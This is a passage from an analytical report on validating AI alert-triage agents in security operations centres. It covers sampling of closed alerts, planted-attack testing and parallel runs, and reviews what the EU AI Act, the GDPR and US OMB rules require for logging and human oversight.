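| Closures only | 8,047 | about 24 |

Stellar Cyber also says that its agent saved analysts 19 minutes of every hour, or about one day a week. But 19 minutes an hour adds up to 12.7 hours in a 40-hour week, which is more than a day and a half. The saving may apply only to hours spent on triage. In the release, the company also doesn't say whether it subtracted the time analysts spend checking the agent. Checking 12,600 verdicts at two minutes each would take 420 hours.

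### Who ran the trials and what analysts saw

Stellar Cyber calls the study independent, but its release does not name who conducted it. An analyst at the research firm EMA and the head of a company that runs its own SOC both praise the results, but the release credits neither with the study. The figures come from end-of-trial reports, which the customers "submitted" according to one Help Net Security article and "received" according to another. If Stellar Cyber wrote the reports itself, the customers may have contributed little more than their alerts. The release refers to a separate document for the full methodology, where a buyer can look for the number of customers and who decided which verdicts were right.

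The type of alert matters too. The release describes models "trained on real-world phishing patterns", a phrase that also appears in Stellar Cyber (2025), a product page about reported emails. If most of the trial alerts were reported emails, the results would be weak evidence of how well the models handle an alert about a file server that connects to forty machines at night.

Analysts probably saw the agent's verdict before they gave their own. According to the manual, the agent classifies alerts before an analyst reviews them, and the analyst can then confirm or override the verdict. In Stellar Cyber's *Phishing Auto Triage*, the alert also arrives with a verdict. The trials may have used a different procedure, but if they followed the manual, some of the agreement could be due to deference like that seen in Microsoft's trial.

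Closures that no analyst reviewed may have inflated the figure even more. The manual recommends prioritizing alerts marked as true positives or inconclusive, so a busy analyst may never look at those marked as false positives. If the trials counted every verdict that nobody overrode as agreement, analysts could have read only the 1,875 escalations, overturned 38 of them and still been recorded as agreeing with the agent 99.7% of the time. The figure would then not measure whether analysts agreed with any of the 8,047 closures.

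Stellar Cyber's communications manager, Lisa Liu, told Help Net Security that the human review step would remain for the foreseeable future because one missed call "could compound into a disastrous incident".

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Even if the analysts don't defer to the agent, the agreement rate only measures how often the agent and the analysts give the same verdict. If they disagree on 0.3% of alerts, their accuracy across all the alerts can differ by at most 0.3 percentage points. If the analysts are right 83% of the time, as they were on the six cases that Moosmann and colleagues chose, an agent that agrees with them 99.7% of the time is right between 82.7% and 83.3% of the time.

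Agreement can also rise because the agent learns from the analysts it is compared with. When an analyst overrides Stellar Cyber's agent, the software adjusts how it evaluates similar alerts. Elastic reports that "AI verdict correctness" in its own SOC rose from 60% to 92%. But it measures correctness against the reasons its analysts gave for closing alerts, and its agents read 30 days of earlier closing reasons for the same rule. CrowdStrike's agent was trained on millions of triage decisions, and the company presents the agent's more than 98% agreement with CrowdStrike's own analysts as proof of accuracy.

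These figures are still useful to a SOC that trusts its analysts and wants an agent to apply their standards consistently, but they can't reveal mistakes the agent and analysts share. An agent that called the 3CX alerts false positives, for example, would have agreed with many of the people handling them. Stellar Cyber's agent also consults VirusTotal, as 3CX did.

### A study with a comparison group

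Comparing analysts who use an agent with analysts who don't can avoid some of these problems. Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) did this with more than 140 people, using simulated alert scenarios and an agent from the vendor Dropzone AI. Those who used the agent finished 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate.

This is better evidence than Stellar Cyber's figures, because in a simulated scenario the researchers can know the right answer without relying on an analyst's verdict. But a handful of scenarios is too few to measure how often an agent misses attacks among thousands of alerts. Buyers also can't tell from the average how well analysts do when the agent is wrong. The alliance is a non-profit, but it announced the report as joint work with Dropzone AI, which had an interest in scenarios that suited its product.

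The study also offers evidence on alert fatigue. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue*, investigations by the group without AI became 29% less complete, and their written steps became 27% shorter. The agent roughly halved the decline in completeness. These results provide some of the direct measurement missing from the research Ndichu and colleagues reviewed. However, fuller notes don't prove that the analysts stayed more attentive, since the agent may have written much of the content.

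After using the agent, 94% of participants viewed AI in security more positively. That may help a SOC introduce an agent, but people who have just had a good experience with one may also check its work less.

### What a clean sample of closures can show

A buyer can test an agent's closures by drawing some at random and having people investigate them from the original logs. If a share *p* of all closures are missed attacks, the probability that *n* random closures contain none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound,

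*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If the true share were higher than this, a sample with no missed attacks would occur less than 5% of the time. For a sample of 300 closures, the bound is 0.99%. Even if a sample of that size contained no missed attacks, Stellar Cyber's 8,047 closures could still include about 80.

| Closures reviewed, none of them a missed attack | Missed attacks that could remain among the 8,047 | Hours at 15 minutes each |
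| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | about 235 | 25 |
| 300 | about 80 | 75 |
| 1,000 | about 22 | 250 |
| 2,000 | about 10 | 500 |
| 7,645 | 0 | 1,911 |

The larger samples do slightly better than the formula because they cover a substantial part of the 8,047 closures. To rule out even one missed attack with 95% confidence, reviewers would have to read 95% of the closures, so the agent would save hardly any work. If a sample of 300 contained one missed attack, the best estimate would be 27 missed attacks among all the closures, with an upper bound of about 125.

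How bad 80 missed attacks would be depends on how many the agent caught. If all 1,875 escalations were real threats, its recall would be at least 96%. If only 100 were real, its recall could be as low as 56%. The buyer therefore needs to check a sample of the escalations too.

The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every attack they see. With the detection rates from Microsoft's trial (83% without the agent's verdict and 54% with it), a clean sample of 300 would allow about 96 missed attacks if reviewers didn't see the verdicts and about 148 if they did. Hiding the verdicts takes little effort, as long as the sample also includes some escalated alerts.

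### Sampling by risk

A missed attack on an administrator's account can do far more damage than one on a spare laptop, so it makes sense to review a larger share of the closures that involve important systems. Suppose 500 of the 8,047 closures involve administrator accounts or important servers. The SOC could review all 500 and a random 200 of the remaining 7,547. If the reviewers find no attacks, then none of the 500 was a missed attack, unless the reviewers made a mistake, but the other 7,547 could still include up to about 110 missed attacks.

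A random sample of 700 from all the closures would take the same time and lower the overall limit to about 32, but it would leave more than 450 of the high-risk closures unread. I would usually choose the first plan, because it protects the systems where a miss would do the most harm, and its random sample of 200 can still reveal problems nobody anticipated.

If the SOC samples this way, it has to weight the results. A missed attack among the random 200 represents about 38 in the ordinary group, while one among the 500 counts once. Reporting "two misses in 700 reviews" would hide this difference.

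### Planting attacks and running the agent in parallel

Successful attacks are so rare that a random sample may contain none. A buyer can get better evidence by planting attacks, such as by having testers use a stolen-password technique on a test account or run a harmless program that behaves like malware. The sensors then raise real alerts, which the agent receives among the ordinary ones. Only a few people should know the test dates, and they need a way to stop the response before anyone disconnects an important server.

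If the agent escalates 59 out of 59 planted attacks, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is just under 5%. This bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, so the testers should vary the techniques. They should also count each attack once, however many alerts it raises.

At least one planted attack should start with a minor alert and grow worse. According to Stellar Cyber's manual, when new alerts join a case the agent has already analysed, the agent automatically analyses it again only if the severity score rises by at least 10 points. A score that is already high may not rise that much, and then an analyst has to request a new analysis. The test would show whether analysts make these requests.

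Before the agent may close anything, the SOC can run it in parallel with its analysts:

1. The agent judges every alert, but the system hides its verdicts from the analysts and blocks it from closing anything.
2. The analysts work as before and record their own verdicts and reasons.
3. Another person, who sees neither verdict, investigates the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements.
4. The SOC allows the agent to close only those types of alert for which it stayed within an error limit agreed before the trial.

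Without the sample of agreements, the SOC would miss mistakes that the agent and the analyst both made. Hiding the agent's verdicts from analysts also gives a more accurate measure of agreement. If agreement fell from 99.7% to 90% when the verdicts were hidden, much of the original figure was probably due to analysts deferring to the agent.

The manual suggests starting with critical alerts, reviewing the verdicts for a week and expanding if the results are satisfactory. A week may be too short. Stellar Cyber's trials together produced about 450 closures a week, and a customer with a tenth of that volume would have 45 to review. Even if all 45 were correct, up to 6% of closures could be missed attacks. The parallel run should therefore end after a set number of reviewed closures and planted attacks rather than after a fixed period.

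### Why a validation expires

*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) shows how quickly test results can become outdated. In the system it describes, a language model writes a triage procedure based on 100 past alerts from a large company's SOC and revises it repeatedly. It keeps a version only if that version escalates every alert in the set that analysts had escalated. The researchers then tested the procedures on 150 later alerts for each of four types and averaged the results over three runs.

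| Type of alert | Accuracy on earlier alerts | Accuracy on later alerts | Recall on later alerts | Later alerts that analysts had escalated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phishing emails | 78% | 63% | 100% | 66 |
| Suspicious programs on a machine | 76% | 78% | 81% | 60 |
| Access to stored credentials | 91% | 54% | 100% | 19 |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 99% | 98% | 100% | 5 |

Accuracy on the credential alerts fell because the company had installed new software. About 88% of the later harmless alerts came from programs that had not appeared in the earlier data, such as new security tools and employee applications. The agent dismissed 87.5% of harmless alerts from familiar programs but only 47.4% of those from new ones. These mistakes created extra work for analysts, but the agent missed no alert that they had escalated.

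For suspicious programs, the agent missed about 12 of the 60 alerts that analysts had escalated, even though its accuracy rose slightly. A SOC that monitored only accuracy would have overlooked these missed threats and investigated the credential alerts, where the agent was only overcautious. Chen and colleagues therefore propose regularly checking a sample of closed alerts and starting a new round of revisions as soon as a check finds one that the agent should have escalated.

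Even perfect recall is weak evidence when it is measured on only a few alerts. A tool that catches all five alerts about contact with an attacker's server could still miss up to 45% of such alerts in the long run.

A validation can also become outdated when neither the agent nor the software has changed. Chen and colleagues treat the analysts' verdicts not as ground truth but as the company's current standard, which depends on its priorities and risk tolerance. In their example, analysts used to escalate alerts about a known malicious address but may safely dismiss them once the firewall blocks it. The standard can also become stricter. If a company decided to investigate every Linux download, as the SOC in the study by Moosmann and colleagues does, an agent trained to dismiss them would immediately start making mistakes, and its old test score would be correct only for the previous standard.

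Updating the agent with recent verdicts can solve this, but the verdicts need to come from people. Once an agent closes alerts by itself, the recent verdicts include its own. If nobody reviews these independently, the next version may learn the previous version's mistakes and appear to agree with the SOC even more closely.

Vendors also change their products. Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber 7.0 adds measurable workflows for AI-powered SOCs* (2026) describes a version announced in October, two months after the trial results. Customers can now turn on automated triage for individual queues of cases, so the agent may handle different alerts from those in the trials. The new version also measures how long cases wait for an analyst and how long they take to resolve. These measures would have helped Capita, but both times would also fall if the agent wrongly closed attacks within seconds.

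A SOC should repeat its tests after a large software rollout and after any change to the model, its instructions, the product version or what analysts must escalate. It can keep the alerts from its planted attacks and replay them in an afternoon, but it needs to add new attacks so that nobody tunes the agent to the old ones. If a check finds a missed attack, the SOC should stop the agent from closing that type of alert and re-examine those it has already closed, since the same mistake may have hidden other attacks.

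## What the law requires to be logged and reviewed

A SOC that never repeats its tests or reviews a closed alert may still be complying with the law. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has some of the most detailed legal rules on logging and reviewing AI decisions, but they cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which probably excludes most security monitoring tools. Data protection law applies to nearly every SOC but is much less detailed. US federal agencies have separate rules for AI and for logs.

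### Logs and oversight under the AI Act

The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For an AI triage agent, the provider is the vendor and the deployer is the organisation that runs the SOC.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those systems must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

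No such list exists for a triage agent. Suppose an agent closes the alert about the file server that contacted forty machines at 02:14. A log with the time, the model version and the verdict might satisfy a lenient reading of Article 12, but an auditor could not tell from it whether the agent had looked for a scan schedule or whether an analyst had checked the verdict. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues for a stricter reading, under which logs of system events alone are insufficient when people and AI share the work. According to the paper, many serious failures come from how people delegate and oversee tasks, which such logs do not capture.

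Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation;
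- interrupt the system so that it stops safely.

A buyer could check most of these in a demonstration, for example by asking the vendor to reopen an alert the agent has closed. The duty on automation bias is weaker than it looks, because the analysts in Microsoft's trial knew roughly how often the agent was wrong and many still followed its mistakes. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch. It requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, and even there it allows exceptions.

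According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the regulator. They are otherwise free to organise the oversight as they like. If the provider's instructions do not mention re-examining dismissed alerts, Article 26 does not expressly require that check.

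Deployers must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. When the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may hold the logs instead. Providers must also keep the logs they control, as the copy of the Act in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms. A customer that wants to audit the agent should therefore make sure the contract gives it access to the logs.

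### Postponed until December 2027

None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them without changing their content. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III), and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that are safety components of regulated products, such as lifts, or are regulated products themselves.

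Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt from the duties until their design changes significantly. The exemption extends to new copies of the same product, so a vendor could sell an unchanged product for years without complying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The regulation does not specify whether replacing the language model inside an agent counts as a significant change. It would be strange if it did not, because AIDA's errors varied greatly between models.

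Providers and deployers of every kind of AI tool must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, although the 2026 amendment makes clear that they need not guarantee any particular level. For a SOC, this could mean teaching analysts how often the agent misses attacks and which kinds.

### A tool that flags malware

A system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, human involvement does not change that purpose, so a vendor cannot avoid the rules merely by having an analyst approve each verdict. By the same reasoning, an agent that closes alerts by itself is no more high-risk than one that only gives advice, even though its mistakes are harder to catch.

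Annex III does not list detecting malware on an ordinary office network. The nearest entry covers safety components in critical infrastructure, meaning digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Recital 55 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes". Recitals do not create duties, but courts and regulators use them to interpret the articles.

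The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page describes a very similar case, in which an AI tool monitors an electricity grid's networks and alerts security staff to possible intrusions or malware. The Commission considers this tool outside the high-risk class because it serves only cybersecurity and runs independently of the systems that control the grid. It classes AI in cameras and radar that directly protect a site's perimeter as high-risk. Only the perimeter software would have to meet the Act's logging and oversight rules, even though an intrusion through the network might do as much damage as a physical one.

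The answer could change if the malware tool also acted on the grid, for example by disconnecting a controller whenever it suspected malware. The tool would then no longer be independent of the control systems. If a false positive could disable an emergency shutdown, the tool could also meet the Act's definition of a safety component, which includes components whose failure endangers people or property. On the Commission's reading, the power company would also have to be one that its government has formally identified as critical.

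Other examples on the same page leave the exact boundary unclear. The Commission treats a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in the grid's operating data and supports decisions about matters such as shutdowns, but excludes one that detects such anomalies for a human operator to check. An operator who checks an anomaly is presumably deciding what to do about it, so a provider could struggle to tell which example fits its product. The exclusion also seems to conflict with the Commission's position that human involvement makes no difference.

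For the ordinary malware tool, the AI Act leaves the logging and review of dismissed alerts to the SOC. Cybersecurity laws such as the EU's NIS2 Directive may still require a power company to monitor its networks and handle incidents.

### A tool that scores employees

Suppose a company's software gives every employee a daily risk score between 0 and 100, based on how many files they copy, when they log in and whether they have handed in their notice. A score above 80 raises an alert in the SOC, because the employee might be about to take customer lists to a competitor.

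Annex III includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission considers either monitoring or evaluating to be enough, and gives "employee risk profiling" as an example of what behaviour can cover. That seems to describe this tool. But the draft also excludes systems that employers use "purely and exclusively" for certain purposes, including protecting property and company assets. Customer lists are a company asset, so the exclusion may apply here.

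The classification may therefore depend on who receives the score. If it stays within the SOC, the exclusion plausibly applies. If managers also see it when deciding on promotions, the tool evaluates behaviour for employment purposes and is high-risk. Some situations between these two are harder to classify. For example, an analyst investigates a score of 87, finds that the employee has emailed a customer list to a rival, and refers the matter to human resources. The tool has protected an asset, but its output has also started a disciplinary case. None of the examples on the European Commission's *Employment* page concerns insider threats, so companies have little guidance here.

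A company could reduce the uncertainty by giving human resources the email and the file records that the analyst has verified, but not the score. This would also be fairer to the employee, who would find it much easier to respond to an accusation about a particular email than to a score of 87.

Providers of some Annex III systems can claim an exemption by showing that the system poses no significant risk, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) points out that the exemption is unavailable to systems that profile people. A tool that scores employees on their conduct clearly profiles them, so it would not qualify.

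An employer can also turn a low-risk product into a high-risk one by changing its purpose. If the vendor sells the software only for protecting data and the employer starts using its scores in appraisals, the employer may take over the provider's duties, including those on logging and oversight. Under the amended Act, the original vendor must normally supply the necessary documentation, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the employer could be responsible for software whose inner workings it cannot document.

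If the tool is high-risk, the employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives about it before using it. Security teams may dislike this, since an insider who knows about the scoring could copy files more slowly to avoid detection. However, this duty would not require the employer to warn a particular suspect about an investigation.

### When an alert leads to action against a person

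The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not a tool is high-risk, because login records and emails usually identify people. The AI Act does not change the GDPR's requirements.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

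Suppose a tool automatically locks an account after a suspicious login. If the employee can call the help desk and be working again in 20 minutes, the effect is probably too small for Article 22 to apply. A courier who loses a week's income because the lock also blocks new jobs has a much stronger case. Dismissal would certainly be significant enough, and a formal warning could be too if it threatens the employee's pay or position.

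Article 22 can still apply when a person approves the decision. European data protection authorities expect the reviewer to consider the relevant evidence and to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to grant a loan. By the same reasoning, an insider-threat score might count as the decision if managers nearly always follow it.

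An employer who wants to rely on human review therefore needs evidence that it took place. A ticket could record who reviewed the alert, which records they opened and what the employee said in response to it. The employer could also track how often reviewers disagree with the tool's recommendations. If reviewers approved all of the last 200, each within a minute, the review would be hard to defend.

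Article 22 helps people the organisation acts against, so in a SOC it mainly guards against harmful false positives. When an analyst or agent dismisses an alert, nobody knows there is a decision to contest. If the alert was a real attack and the intruder steals customer records, the customers can't use Article 22 to challenge the dismissal.

They have to rely on Article 32, the general duty to keep personal data secure. It requires measures appropriate to the risk, taking account of cost and the state of the art, and mentions a process for regularly testing whether those measures work. The UK's version of this duty was part of the basis for the Capita penalty. Article 32 does not specify how long to keep a ticket or how many dismissals to re-examine, but a SOC whose agent closes thousands of alerts a month unchecked would have trouble showing that it tests its measures. The SOC may not learn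 what the regulator considers appropriate until after a breach.

### US federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget sets rules for how US federal agencies use AI. Private companies do not have to follow them. Under its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, a use of AI is high-impact if the output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, employment or safety, or on critical infrastructure. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, train the operators and provide human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also give people affected by a decision a way to appeal.

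An agency would probably not treat a tool as high-impact if it only flags malware for an analyst to investigate. The insider-threat tool is more likely to qualify, at least if its scores lead to disciplinary action. The agency makes this judgement itself, and a senior official can waive some of the requirements.

Most agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory covers CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Outsiders can learn from these inventories that an agency uses AI to look for unusual network traffic, which few private companies disclose about themselves. But each entry describes a tool as a whole, so even a thorough one could not show whether analysts were right to dismiss a particular alert.

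OMB dealt with logs separately in its 2021 memorandum M-21-31, which told agencies to keep most types of log for 12 months in active storage and a further 18 months in cheaper, slower storage. The table compares these periods with the 241 days that *CORTEX* gives for identifying and containing a breach, and with the roughly 27 months that passed before Capita claimed that its software had stopped the malicious script.

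| Rule or guidance | Minimum period | Logs left after 241 days? | Logs left after 27 months? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, automatic logs of high-risk systems | 6 months | No | No |
| SIEM and SOAR guidance, administrative and security logs | 1 year | Yes | No |
| OMB memorandum, most types of log | 30 months | Yes | Yes |

The AI Act's six-month retention period applies to what the AI system records, while OMB's 30 months apply mainly to computer and network logs. An auditor with 30 months of network logs could reinvestigate a dismissed alert, but the logs would not show why the analyst dismissed it. Neither memorandum sets a share of dismissed alerts that an agency must review, so a federal SOC, like a private one, has to choose its own sample.
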